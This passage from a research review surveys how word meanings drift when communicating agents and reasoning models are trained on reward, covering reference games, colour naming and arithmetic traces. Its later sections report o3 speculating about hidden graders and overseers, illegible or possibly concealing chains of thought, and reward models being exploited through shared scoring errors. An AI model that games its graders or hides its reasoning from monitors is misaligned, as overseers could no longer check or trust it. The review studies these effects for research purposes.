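But a listener's win rate depends on its skill as well as on whether it and the speaker give words the same meanings. The multitask listener already won more often with its own speaker, and a more skilled listener will tend to win more with any speaker. To separate the two effects, we can compare how much each listener's win rate fell when the speaker trained only on human data replaced its own.

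| Listener, original game | Own speaker | Speaker trained on human data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | 65.7 | 48.4 | 17.3 |
| Multitask | 76.5 | 60.7 | 15.8 |
| Single-task, longer | 86.9 | 59.2 | 27.7 |
| Multitask, longer | 90.6 | 67.2 | 23.4 |

With standard training, the drops are almost the same, so the multitask listener already had most of its 12-point lead when each listener played with its own speaker. The difference in training also matters. When both listeners play 45,000 games in total, the single-task listener scores 59.2 percent and the multitask listener 60.7 percent, a gap that chance could easily produce in the 2,000 games behind each figure. On this basis, the multitask listener's leads in versions D, E and F also shrink, to between 2.4 and 4.2 points.

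The drops do not measure drift alone either. The speaker trained on human data is a weaker strategist because it never learned from winning, so even a listener with perfect English would win less often when following its orders. Longer training increased the drop for both listeners, which could mean that they drifted further from English or that their own speakers had become much better at choosing orders.

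The partner-swap test is more useful for showing that most of the language survived. Paired with the same speaker, which was trained on human data, the original listener won 30.3 percent of its games and the single-task listener won 48.4 percent. Training on wins had made the listener better at carrying out human-style orders overall, even though it now misread some of them. If most of the unit words had lost their meanings, its win rate would probably have fallen. A change in one word may not show up in the win rate, so the table of orders and units built is better evidence for "swordman".

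Jacob and colleagues did not try the opposite swap, in which a speaker trained to win gives orders to a listener trained only on human data. Their tests therefore cover drift only in the listener. The speakers may also have changed what they used "swordman" to ask for.

Swapping partners can do far more damage when agents start without any human language. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), agents that had invented their own code succeeded 98 percent of the time with their training partner and 14 percent with partners from other runs. Matching the symbols of two codes recovered less than a quarter of the lost success. The listeners in the strategy game kept much more in common with outsiders because they all started from the same human orders.

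### Later tests of the idea

Jacob and colleagues based their remedy partly on studies showing that words in human languages survive better in larger populations and when people use them more often. They suggested that future work could combine different tasks with larger groups of agents. Several later studies are relevant to parts of this idea, but they do not repeat the comparison of the units ordered with the units built.

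A larger group may not help if all its members have the same needs. In *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) argue that the agents in a fixed group gradually become alike and settle on the same private conventions. In the two-button equations, too, a second speaker with the same task and the same bad habits does not prevent drift.

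Gupta and colleagues therefore kept adding speakers to the group during training. Each round, they trained a listener to adapt quickly to every speaker collected so far, then trained the latest speaker with that listener. They trained this speaker further on human descriptions and added it to the group. Their agents did better with human partners than agents from earlier methods in two reference games, one with photographs and one with sentences. But the method combines a changing group with repeated training on human language, so the improvement does not come from the variety of speakers alone.

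In Mu and Goodman's *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021), speaker agents had to describe what a set of objects had in common instead of picking out a single object. The agents' codes became more systematic and easier to interpret. This supports the view that broader communicative needs produce a more orderly code, but these agents invented their codes from scratch, so they had no English meanings to preserve.

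A simpler way to prevent listener-side drift is to freeze the listener, as Lazaridou and colleagues did in the picture game. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) also did this, partly to limit drift, in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, where a speaker summarized a passage and a listener had to answer a question from the summary. In the strategy game, freezing the listener would have preserved the pretrained meaning of "swordman". But it would also have left the listener no better at fighting than the people it imitated, and improving on them was a main reason for training the two agents together.

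Jacob's thesis, *Learning Effective and Human-like Policies for Strategic, Multi-Agent Games* (2022), restates the multitask result and then develops another way of staying close to human behaviour, a search method that draws on human demonstrations. In the board game Diplomacy, this method earned far more reward than imitation and predicted human moves about as well. Players in that version of the game cannot exchange messages, however, so the experiment does not test whether words keep their meanings.

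The most direct successor to the table of orders and units is *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), which checks one word at a time. Researchers show several agents the same events, compare how they apply each term, and certify the terms on which disagreement stays below a limit. Agents then reason only with certified terms, which reduced disagreement by 51 percent in fine-tuned language models and by 72 to 96 percent in simulations. Repeating the test can detect later drift. However, the test compares agents only with one another, so if every agent had come to use "swordman" for spearmen, the word would pass. A check on human meaning would also need to test people, or a listener trained only on human data, alongside the agents.

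## Naming shapes and colours: words that spread, merge or lose their use

In the strategy game, what the listener built could depend on the enemy's army and earlier orders as well as the word in the current order. Games about coloured shapes allow fewer explanations, because researchers know every property that a word could refer to. In studies of these games, some words came to cover several things, some came to cover a narrower range, and others were replaced by a neighbouring word.

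### Words that the listener never learned

Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners!*, used a reference game in which a speaker describes a target, one of three pictures of coloured shapes, in up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). They first trained several listeners on correct captions such as "blue circle" and froze them. They then trained a speaker to make one of these listeners choose the target. The speaker never learned from captions.

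They compared two vocabularies. The small one had only the 15 tokens needed for the captions. The large one had the roughly 51,000 tokens of the language model GPT-2, so most of them never appeared in the listener's training. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on new games and the share of the speaker's tokens that also occur in the captions.

| Vocabulary | Own listener | Held-out listener | Tokens from the captions |
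|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| 51,000 tokens | 94 | 36 | 1 |

Random guessing among three pictures would be right 33 percent of the time. The speaker with the large vocabulary could therefore describe new pictures to its own listener, but it conveyed almost nothing to another listener trained on the same kind of captions.

The speaker's messages were gibberish. For a picture captioned "red shape", it sent a string made up of "suppressed", "Mix" and "Pagan". For a gray shape, the string included "Macedichickarios". Neither agent had ever learned what "suppressed" means in English. Wang and colleagues call the result semantic drift, but these were not fluent messages whose words changed meaning. The result does show how a word can gain a private meaning when the speaker learns and the listener is frozen.

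They attribute this to the listener being overconfident about words outside its training. The listener converts even a token that never occurred in training into numbers. These are probably left over from the random values the network started with, and they happen to match some pictures better than others. Given such a token, the listener gave one picture nearly all the probability, when ideally it would have given each picture one third.

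The speaker's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the target. If the token "suppressed" happens to make the listener 98 percent sure of a red target, the reward is ln 0.98, or −0.02, about as good as for the word "red". An ideal listener would give the target a probability of only ⅓, so the reward would be ln ⅓, or −1.10, and the speaker would soon stop using the token. Many of the 51,000 tokens match a target by accident, like "suppressed" in this example, and only a handful are real colour and shape words.

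The speaker with 15 tokens also lost 10 points when it changed listeners. All its words were familiar, so some may have picked up slightly different uses, which would be closer to semantic drift. The study doesn't include a table of what each word referred to, so we cannot tell.

### An ensemble of thirty listeners

The remedy was to train the speaker with an ensemble, a group of listeners whose probabilities are averaged:

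L(target | message) = (1/*n*) · Σ L*ⱼ*(target | message)

Each of the *n* listeners started from different random values and learned from different captions. Suppose three of them receive "suppressed", and each assigns a probability of 98 percent to a different picture and 1 percent to each of the other two. The average is one third for every picture, so using the token brings no more reward than guessing. All three learned "red" from captions, so they agree about it and using the word still brings a high reward.

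As the ensemble grew from 1 listener to 30, the gap between training listeners and held-out listeners closed, and the share of tokens that appeared in the captions rose from 1 percent to 48 percent. Even with 30 listeners, the messages were not fluent. For example, the speaker sent "gray gray gray" for the gray shape.

Wang and colleagues also tried a substitute that needs less compute, running a single listener up to 30 times with random parts switched off, a technique called dropout. This listener remained overconfident, and its speaker did no better with held-out listeners, probably because versions of one network share too many quirks.

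Even separate listeners can make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse groups of language models that score answers. If the errors of *J* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the group averages out error only as well as this number of independent judges:

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

With 30 judges and a correlation of 0.3, the result is about 3. Adding more judges barely helps, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports the same limit in experiments with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Ensembles reduced exploitation of scoring errors and worked better when their members were pretrained separately. Some exploits still worked because every member made similar errors.

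This suggests that ensembles are better at removing gibberish than at protecting familiar words. Listeners' responses to a token they have never seen are accidental, so they tend to cancel out when averaged. Their mistakes about a common word may come from the captions they all learned from, and averaging doesn't remove those mistakes. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Detecting one requires an outside measure of quality, and they warn that a held-out judge of the same kind may not be independent enough to provide it.

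Another approach is to make the training listener more like a person. Wright and Suhr trained a listener to predict where people look as they hear a description, and rewarded a speaker according to those predictions. This raised people's success with the speaker by about 5 percentage points, to 80.0 percent, and cut its descriptions to an average of 4.0 words.

### A teacher that drifts and a student that imitates it

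An ensemble changes the listener's side of the game. Seeded iterated learning, the method of Lu and colleagues, instead interrupts the speaker's training before a private code can settle. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Copy the current speaker and listener, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on task reward for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher speaker describe a set of situations, always using its most likely message.
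4. Train the student speaker for a short time to imitate these messages.
5. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener to succeed with it.

The student speaker never learns directly from task reward. It starts each cycle with its weights from the previous one. When Lu and colleagues started each cycle from the original pretrained model instead, task success soon stopped improving. The speaker learns from human sentences only during pretraining, before the first cycle.

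The method should favour the original language for two reasons. The student starts each imitation phase from weights that predate the teacher's latest drift. It also trains too briefly to memorize everything the teacher writes, so it mainly learns regular patterns. If the teacher usually writes "bowl" for bowls but "plate" for a few odd ones, the student will probably learn the general rule and miss the exceptions.

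In one test, Lu and colleagues varied the length of the imitation phase. Longer imitation did no harm when the student copied only the teacher's most likely messages, but it made the student's language worse when the student copied the teacher's full set of probabilities. This supports the idea that incomplete copying protects the language.

However, this filter works only against irregular uses. A teacher that swaps "bowl" and "plate" in every message follows a rule as simple as the English one, so brief imitation doesn't favour English. Keeping the English meanings then depends on the student's starting point, so the teacher must not train for too long. Lu and colleagues found that an intermediate length worked best. With very short task training, imitation kept disrupting what the teachers learned, and with very long training, the students copied a language that had already drifted.

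### An object game with 25 words

Lu and colleagues built a game to follow individual words. Its objects have five properties, each with five possible values. The language has 25 words, one for each value, and a message has five words, one for each property. The listener must recover the object from the message. There are 3,125 possible objects, but the agents learned the language from 10 of them and then trained on reward with another 30. With more examples at the start, the agents solved the whole game in the original language, so there was no drift to study.

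The researchers measured the share of words that matched the original language and the share of properties that the listener recovered. Both began at about 65 percent on new objects. Ordinary joint training raised both, but the listener ended up recovering more properties than the speaker named correctly, so it was getting some properties right from the wrong words. Seeded iterated learning scored clearly higher on both measures.

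They also followed the words for one property value during joint training. The correct word, number 22, was the most likely at first, but word 21, which originally stood for another value of the same property, gradually replaced it. The published plot follows only one value, so word 21 may have kept its original meaning as well, or word 22 may have taken that meaning over, so that the two words swapped.

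For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained a pair of agents that started with no language. In the resulting table of words and property values, single words stood for several values. A word might mean both a colour and a shape. Such a pair can still succeed if the listener combines the words, since two ambiguous words together may fit only one object. A person could not read these messages with a word-by-word dictionary. The agents that started from the original language had tables much closer to one word for each value, so pretraining prevented most of this reuse.

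### Rare words in the translation game

In the translation game, seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and left the English score unchanged. In the image test, the method likewise preserved the content of the English messages but did not improve it. The matching model picked the right photograph for 21.9 percent of the messages before joint training, 9.7 percent after ordinary joint training and 21.7 percent after seeded iterated learning.

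The protection also lasted only while the cycle continued. When Lu and colleagues switched from the cycle to ordinary joint training partway through, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising.

Rare words drifted even while the cycle continued. Where the human caption has a "heart shaped lollipop", the message has repeated fragments beginning with "data". In other printed examples, "data" fragments replace mentions of burgers, skiers and a lodge. A rival method, which mixes task training with further training on human sentences, did something similar with "kind", producing "fighting in a kind of a kind" for a boxing match and "a man doing the kind on a black barbecue" for a man cooking burgers. In these examples, one common word or fragment has apparently spread over many rare meanings. But Lu and colleagues selected the examples by hand. They also do not print the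 German translations, so the listener may have learned what "kind" stood for in each sentence or may have lost the information.

A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), compared the two methods over longer training. Mixing in human sentences worked for about 150,000 steps, then the English score suddenly collapsed. Giving the human sentences more weight only delayed the collapse, and it lowered the German score. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its speakers assigned lower probabilities to real human translations. Training the teachers on human sentences as well as on reward avoided the collapse and gave the best English score, but only partly restored the probabilities assigned to human translations.

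Repeated imitation can damage a language when nothing tests whether the messages are useful. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two language models for ten generations, with each generation learning from text produced by the one before. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This consistency rose to 0.47 over about three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Discarding a random 30 percent of the text each time did not prevent the fall, but it helped to keep the 70 percent that scored best on tests such as whether a reader could answer questions from the text. As the theory predicts, rare forms disappeared before common ones. In seeded iterated learning, the teachers' task training may provide a similar test of usefulness, although Guo and colleagues did not study that method or word meanings.

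### How far a colour word reaches

With colour words, researchers can measure how far a meaning has moved as well as whether it has changed. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2025), a speaker sends a single word and a listener picks one of three colour patches. The agents first learned from about 12,400 rounds in which people had succeeded with one word, then trained together on reward.

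To measure drift, the researchers averaged the colours that the agents gave a certain name, and averaged the colours that people gave the same name. They then calculated the distance between the two averages in a colour space where distances roughly match how different colours look. Black and white are 100 units apart in this space. The average distance over all the words in use was 20.3 units after the agents learned from people and 47.3 after they trained on reward.

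The rise affected some messages more than others. For example, when the other patches looked very different, people called one patch "green", and so did two agents, both before and after reward training. When the other two patches were shades of green, people called the same patch "sage" and both agents at first called it "olive". After reward training, one agent called it "purple" and the other "gray", presumably because each had settled on whatever word worked with its own partner.

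Zhang and colleagues then varied how similar the three colours were during reward training. "Pink" covered a broad range after training only on dissimilar colours, and a much narrower one after training only on similar colours. "Mustard", "grapes", "fuchsia" and "blue" showed the same pattern. We would expect this from the reward. If the other patches are green and blue, "pink" can include light red or purple without causing a mistake, but if all three patches are pink, a word that fits them all brings little reward.

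But these are selected words. The average range across all words was about the same whichever colours the agents trained on, and so was the number of words in use. The experiment therefore shows that difficulty can widen or narrow the range of some words, but not that it does so across a whole vocabulary.

### More listeners can mean more drift

In a follow-up, *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) looked at the shape of each word's range. Human colour words tend to cover one connected region, so if two shades are both "green", the shades between them usually are too. The researchers drew the smallest region without dents or gaps around all the colours a word covered, then calculated the fraction of that region the word filled. In their data, people's colour words averaged 0.32, where 1 would mean that a word filled its region completely.

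They also varied the number of listeners and how often the agents practised rare words before reward training. For the results in the lower half of the table, they repeated each rare word's examples until it had 200.

| Training | Words in use | Distance from human meanings | Share of region filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human names only | 13.6 | 10.3 | 0.60 |
| Then reward, 1 listener | 31.8 | 39.7 | 0.24 |
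| Then reward, 30 listeners | 21.7 | 49.2 | 0.31 |
| Human names, extra rare words | 35.9 | 12.2 | 0.42 |
| Then reward, 1 listener | 42.6 | 27.1 | 0.20 |
| Then reward, 30 listeners | 37.2 | 27.7 | 0.26 |

Reward training broke up the range of colours each word covered into scattered patches. Using thirty listeners made the ranges almost exactly as compact as people's, but without extra practice it also moved the words further from their human meanings.

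This seems to contradict the success of the ensemble of 30 listeners in the shape game, but those listeners were frozen, and the speaker had to satisfy all of them at once. In the colour game, the speaker trained with one listener at a time, and each listener learned during its turn. Listeners that can adapt to the speaker's new use of a word do little to preserve its old meaning, however many there are.

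The table also helps show how much of the measured drift is real. Without extra practice, the average distance covers about 14 words before reward training and about 32 afterwards. The added words are mostly rare ones that the agents had learned badly, so the average could rise even if no common word drifted. With extra practice and one listener, the number of words rises only from 36 to 43, but the distance still more than doubles, from 12.2 to 27.1. Most of that rise is probably real drift. The rise is much smaller than without practice, so learning rare words well at the start appears to protect them from drift.

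### Which changes a held-out listener catches

A held-out listener is a common test for drift, but it detects some changes of meaning much better than others. For example, an invented game uses two patches of different colours, drawn equally often from red, pink, blue and green. The held-out listener picks the patch whose colour the word names in English. If neither patch has that colour, it picks one with a similar colour, treating red as similar to pink and blue as similar to green. If neither colour is similar, it guesses. The speaker's own listener has adapted fully. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

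| What happens to the words | Own listener | Held-out listener |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| "Red" and "green" swap | 100 | 58 |
| "Red" and "pink" swap | 100 | 83 |
| "Red" takes over pink, and "pink" falls out of use | 92 | 92 |
| "Red" broadens to pink, except when the other patch is red | 100 | 100 |

The test detects swaps between dissimilar colours better than swaps between similar ones, because a listener that hears "pink" and has to choose between red and blue will still pick red.

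When "red" and "pink" merge into "red", both listeners' scores fall equally. When one patch is red and the other pink, the speaker's own listener can only guess which is meant, and the held-out listener always picks the red one, so each is right half the time. Comparing their scores therefore doesn't reveal the merger, but counting the words in use would show that "pink" had disappeared. If a word broadens only where this causes no confusion, neither listener makes mistakes, and a researcher would have to tabulate which colours the speaker calls "red" to detect the change.

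Narrowing shows up only in hard rounds. Suppose the speaker keeps "pink" for pale pinks and uses "rose" for darker ones, while the held-out listener takes both words to mean any pink. Every message is true, and both listeners succeed when the choice is between a pink patch and a green one. When the choice is between a pale pink and a darker one, the speaker's own listener succeeds but the held-out listener has to guess. Researchers should therefore report easy and hard rounds separately. In the human colour data, only about 15 percent of rounds had three similar colours, so a change like "olive" to "purple" that occurs only in those rounds would barely affect the overall average.

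The size of a failure can also help show whether words have lost their meaning or taken on a new one. In the shape game, held-out listeners scored close to chance, as we would expect if the words meant nothing to them. Listeners can score below chance when a familiar word has a new meaning. When "red" and "green" swap meanings in the invented game, the held-out listener finds a red target only 17 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

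## Familiar words with unfamiliar uses in language models' reasoning

In the games so far, the speaker and the listener were separate networks, but a large language model can be both. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought. The trace resembles a message in a reference game because the model later uses what it wrote, and the reward often depends only on the final answer.

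One difference is that the writer and reader share a single set of weights, so a training update can change how the model uses a word and how it responds to that word at the same time. No separate partner keeps using the old code. This doesn't necessarily make drift easier. If the sender and receiver in the two-button game had to use English with the same probability *p*, the expected reward would be *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and training would lead to the reversed code only if *p* started below one half. For common words, a pretrained language model starts far above one half.

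When the model reads its own trace, it also has more information than a listener in a reference game. It still has the question, and it can reuse the numbers it computed internally while writing. The words in the trace may therefore not need to contain all the information the answer depends on.

### What the proofs about drift require

Sullivan and Koller prove that reward on answers sets no limit on the KL divergence from human language. Their proof uses a model that, for every problem, writes the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the most likely correct answer. They mix a growing share of this model into the starting model. The expected reward never falls, because no model gives better answers than the one they add, but ordinary traces become rarer and the divergence grows without limit.

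In the proof, any sequence of models counts as a training run if the reward never falls. Real training takes small steps from a pretrained model, and Sullivan and Koller cite research suggesting that it tends to find solutions close to its starting point.

Supervised training limits how far the language in a model's reasoning can drift, because its examples include reasoning traces as well as answers. To keep the training loss from rising, the model must keep giving reasonable probabilities to the texts in the dataset, whose distance from human language is fixed. The limit may still allow a lot of drift. Supervised training also preserves whatever language the dataset contains, including any drift in example traces that came from a model that had already drifted.

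Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on drift also limits the reward. Their theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and texts of finite length, and that people have some chance, however small, of writing any trace followed by any answer. The best possible model gives zero probability to every answer except the most likely correct one, which makes the divergence infinite. Mixing a little of this model into the best model within some limit raises the reward, so the mixture must exceed that limit.

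The infinite divergence comes entirely from the answers. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this but still count the divergence as language drift, because correct answers after faulty human reasoning would imply a new interpretation of that reasoning. However, a model can also raise its reward by writing faulty reasoning less often.

In the invented example below, people solve a problem in 90 percent of their attempts, and each answer follows from the reasoning before it. Most of the models produce only reasoning traces that people also write, but produce the sound ones more often than people do. The last model also uses a private code.

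| Model | Correct answers | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Writes as people do | 90% | 0 |
| Sound human reasoning in 99% of traces | 99% | 0.14 nats |
| Sound human reasoning in 99.9% of traces | 99.9% | 0.37 nats |
| Sound human reasoning in 99.9999% of traces | 99.9999% | 1.06 nats |
| Half ordinary human traces, half a private code that always leads to the right answer | 95% | 0.69 nats |

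The models that write only human traces keep the meaning of every word, yet their divergence rises as they make fewer mistakes. The model with the private code has a lower divergence than the nearly perfect model that writes ordinary English, because KL divergence in this direction increases mainly when a model fails to write what people write, and much less when it adds something else. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model's words must change meaning for it to get better at a task.

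### Arithmetic problems and three small models

To find out how much drift occurs, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with human-written solutions. The models were Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with 1 billion weights each, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. Sullivan and Koller trained each model in two separate ways, by rewarding correct final answers and by supervised learning from the human-written solutions. They ran each method five times per model with different random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

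The researchers measured how well other models could follow the traces, because nobody can calculate the divergence from all human language. They cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90 percent of the way through. Three small chat models then guessed the answer from each partial trace without seeing the question. A guess counted as right if it matched the final answer of the model that wrote the trace, even if that answer was wrong.

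In the table, a negative difference means traces were harder to follow after reward training than after supervised training. Each figure is the area under a curve that plots this difference at successive cut-off points. Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy because lower accuracy alone might make a model's traces more confusing.

| Model | Accuracy after reward training | Accuracy after supervised training | Difference for outside readers | Difference for other runs of the same model |
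|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The accuracy columns give each method's best checkpoints. Llama and Gemma became less legible under reward training than under supervised training, while Qwen did not. Sullivan and Koller attribute this difference to how much each model had to learn. Before training, Qwen's first answer was correct for 41 percent of the problems, but it often went on to invent new problems, which replaced the correct answer. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few of the problems before training, so they had to find new ways of reasoning, which the researchers think brought new ways of writing.

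This explanation fits the results, but three models and one dataset are limited evidence for it. Qwen differs from the other two models in size and pretraining as well as initial skill.

For the last column, the readers were other runs of the same model. Llama and Gemma runs trained on reward followed one another's traces less well than supervised runs followed one another's. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. But the supervised runs had all imitated the same human solutions, so we would expect them to share a style. The reward-trained runs had no shared examples to imitate, and differences in their phrasing could make their traces harder to follow even if no word had changed meaning.

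The position of the calculations in a trace also affects this test. After supervised training, one model began its solution to a problem about DVDs with "His first 3 customers bought 3 * 1 = 3 DVDs". After reward training, it first restated how many customers there were and how many of them bought one DVD each. A reader who receives only part of the second trace has fewer calculations to work from, although every sentence is plain English.

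### "The cost of the dog"

Sullivan and Koller's clearest example of a changed use comes from a problem about a man who adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer. Grooming costs $100, with a 30 percent discount for new customers, and the problem doesn't mention the price of the dog. After supervised training, Llama subtracted the discount and gave the cost as $70. After reward training, it began with "The total cost of the dog is $100" and calculated "the total cost of the dog after the discount" before giving the grooming cost as $70.

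Sullivan and Koller conclude that the model confused the cost of the dog with the cost of the grooming. If the model regularly used "the cost of the dog" to mean the cost of a service to the dog, this would be semantic drift, but they print only one such problem. A person paying a groomer might also use the phrase loosely, since everyone there knows what the money is for.

Other traces they print contain similar mismatches. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the reward-trained Llama wrote that the total for Charleston, Toulouse and Seattle was 80 + 160 = 240, although this sum left out Seattle. It then added Seattle's 20 sheep to reach the correct total of 260. Gemma gave "Lily's total friends" as 100, although the problem says that Lily had 50, then added 20 and correctly concluded that Lily and Amy had 120 friends between them.

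In each case, the later steps can use the number without relying on the words in front of it. A wrong label doesn't reduce the reward if the rest of the calculation is correct, and because the reward applies to the whole trace, it makes the wrong label more likely too. But the mislabelled quantities differ from problem to problem, so the errors look more like careless labelling than words taking on settled new meanings.

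*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) counted mismatches of this kind on a larger scale, in a model that names the kind of object a request calls for and draws a box around it in a picture. The model first learned from example traces, then went through 500 steps of reward training, in which the reward depended only on how well the box overlapped the right object. Among correct boxes, the share with the wrong named category rose from 6.54 percent before reward training to 7.94 percent after.

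Of the 10,000 test items, 229 had a correct box with the wrong category only after reward training, compared with 132 only before it. The rise is small but unlikely to be chance. Reward on the box can therefore leave more false statements beside correct answers, and earlier supervised training didn't prevent this. To establish semantic drift, a researcher would also need to check whether the same wrong word kept appearing for the same kind of object.

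### "Wait" as a sign of an error

The word "wait" is better evidence of how a familiar word's use changes, because researchers followed it through many stages of training. Reasoning models often write "wait" before they check or correct a step. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) copied correct partial solutions and inserted one arithmetic error into each copy. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

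They ran this test on OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, before and after reward training:

| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" follows an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" follows correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |

Training changed what a reader can infer from "wait". After training, the word flagged more errors but also produced more false alarms. If 5 percent of steps contain an error, the chance of an error when "wait" appears rises from 11 to 13 percent, and the chance of an error when it doesn't appear falls from about 3.4 to 1.8 percent.

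This is closer to pragmatic drift than to a change in what a word stands for. "Wait" still introduced a second look at a step, but the model wrote it more readily. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more frequent, but their results contradicted this. The word's form also changed. The share written as "Wait" with a comma fell from 88.9 to 37.5 percent, and chains such as "Wait, wait" became more common.

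The study also suggests that such words come from training texts that already contain reasoning traces. "Wait" usually entered a model this way, and reward training then made it more or less common. Kou and colleagues examined 18 cases of reward training on models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word remained almost absent in 17 cases. In one experiment, they taught a model to write "wait" about 7.5 times per 1,000 words and word pieces, and 400 steps of reward training removed it completely.

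An unfamiliar use that appears after reward training may therefore have come from the earlier training texts. The researchers studied one kind of word in models with up to 32 billion weights, so the findings may not hold for other words or larger models.

### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "Redwood"

For larger models, the most direct evidence of changed word use comes from OpenAI. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines traces from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 during training to improve its abilities, before any safety training. "Metagaming" is their term for reasoning about graders or overseers that are not part of the scenario in the prompt. In one test, the model had to report its survey answers to a fictional safety board, and it speculated about a "hidden evaluation" that might compare its answers.

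The researchers tracked the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five such tests. They sorted the uses by whether each word referred to something inside or outside the scenario. The words were rare early in training, but as it continued they became more frequent and more often referred to something outside the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these words because they look ordinary.

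This comes close to a table that tracks what the same words refer to throughout training. But the model's topics also changed over that period. In a wider set of alignment tests, the share of o3's traces that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. A model that writes more about its overseers will use more words for them, and "watchers" is an ordinary English word for people who watch. The word's referent changed because the topic did, and a reader would probably understand it.

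"Scoreboard" and "aggregator" are better candidates for semantic drift. An English speaker could guess that "scoreboard" meant a grading system, as with a new metaphor, but might also take it literally. In one test, the model plays a repeated game and tries to maximize its score, so the word could mean the score in that game or the grade for the whole test. To tell whether a word's meaning changed or the model just started discussing a new topic, researchers would need to know which word the model used each time it referred to the grader, both early and late in training.

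"Redwood", from the name of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, may have taken on a wider meaning. METR, an independent evaluator, noticed while testing OpenAI's GPT-5 that the model seemed to use the name for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In OpenAI's five tests, "Redwood" was more frequent than "OpenAI". METR was not sure whether GPT-5 was mistaken about who had written the test. If GPT-5 wrongly believed that Redwood Research had written it, the model was still using the name in its original sense. However, OpenAI's examples cover deception, evaluation and alignment more generally, which fits a wider meaning better than a single mistake.

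### "Disclaim", "illusions" and "vantage"

Other words in o3's traces are strange enough for any reader to notice. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in a joint report by Apollo Research and OpenAI on models that act deceptively, compared how often words appeared in the traces and in ordinary web text. "Marinade" was one of the extreme cases. According to their figures, given in 1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), the word was 8,344 times as frequent as in ordinary text when o3 worked on science questions, and 6,943 times as frequent in tests of its alignment.

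These figures show that the word appeared in more than one kind of task, but not that its meaning changed, because a model can overuse a word in its normal sense or repeat it with no sense at all. In one trace that OpenAI prints, the model reasons that its overseers "can inspect vantage of conversation", where "vantage" might stand for a view or record of the conversation. No reading of that kind seems possible in a passage that 1a3orn quotes, which shows structural drift: "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

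1a3orn lists six possible explanations of odd words in traces, which may operate together, and works out what each would predict.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A new language that helps the model think | Performance falls sharply without the odd words, and a few of them are very common while most are rare, as in human languages |
| Leftovers with no function | Performance hardly changes without them |
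| Filler that helps the model abandon a failed approach | The odd words come in long blocks, and performance falls somewhat without them |
| Deliberate concealment | They are more common when a person is likely to check the trace |
| Random drift | A penalty on them costs nothing in performance |
| A clash between learned habits | They appear mainly with unusual questions |

The model used "marinade" slightly more often in science questions than in tests where it might have had something to hide, which is evidence against concealment. There is also some evidence that the drift is not purely random. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, rewarded its R1 model for keeping to one language in its traces, performance fell slightly. But mixing languages is different from giving an English word a new meaning, so this result may not apply to "vantage" or "illusions".

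Leftovers would arise because one reward covers the whole trace, including any word the model happened to repeat on its way to the right answer. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins while wearing red socks and then wears them to every important match. A commenter on the essay quotes a passage from Meta's report on CWM, a coding model, that fits this account. According to the passage, gibberish usually earned less reward and declined early in training, but it could increase later if some traces containing it succeeded.

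The repetition in o3 may also be a by-product of safety training, which OpenAI did after training the model on capabilities, partly by supervised learning on traces. Some researchers who have read o3's traces from before the safety training attribute most of the long runs of "disclaim" and "illusions" to it, since the earlier traces contain far less repetition. Others reply that even the earlier traces are much harder to read than those of other companies' models. OpenAI has not published a controlled comparison that would settle this. But the new uses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" appeared before any safety training, so safety training cannot have caused them.

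### Removing the passages that people cannot read

If odd passages help a model reach its answer, removing them should lower its accuracy. Jose (2025) reported such a drop in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary of the paper, several leading models wrote nonsensical passages within otherwise valid traces and did considerably worse when these were removed. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the models could still use these passages.

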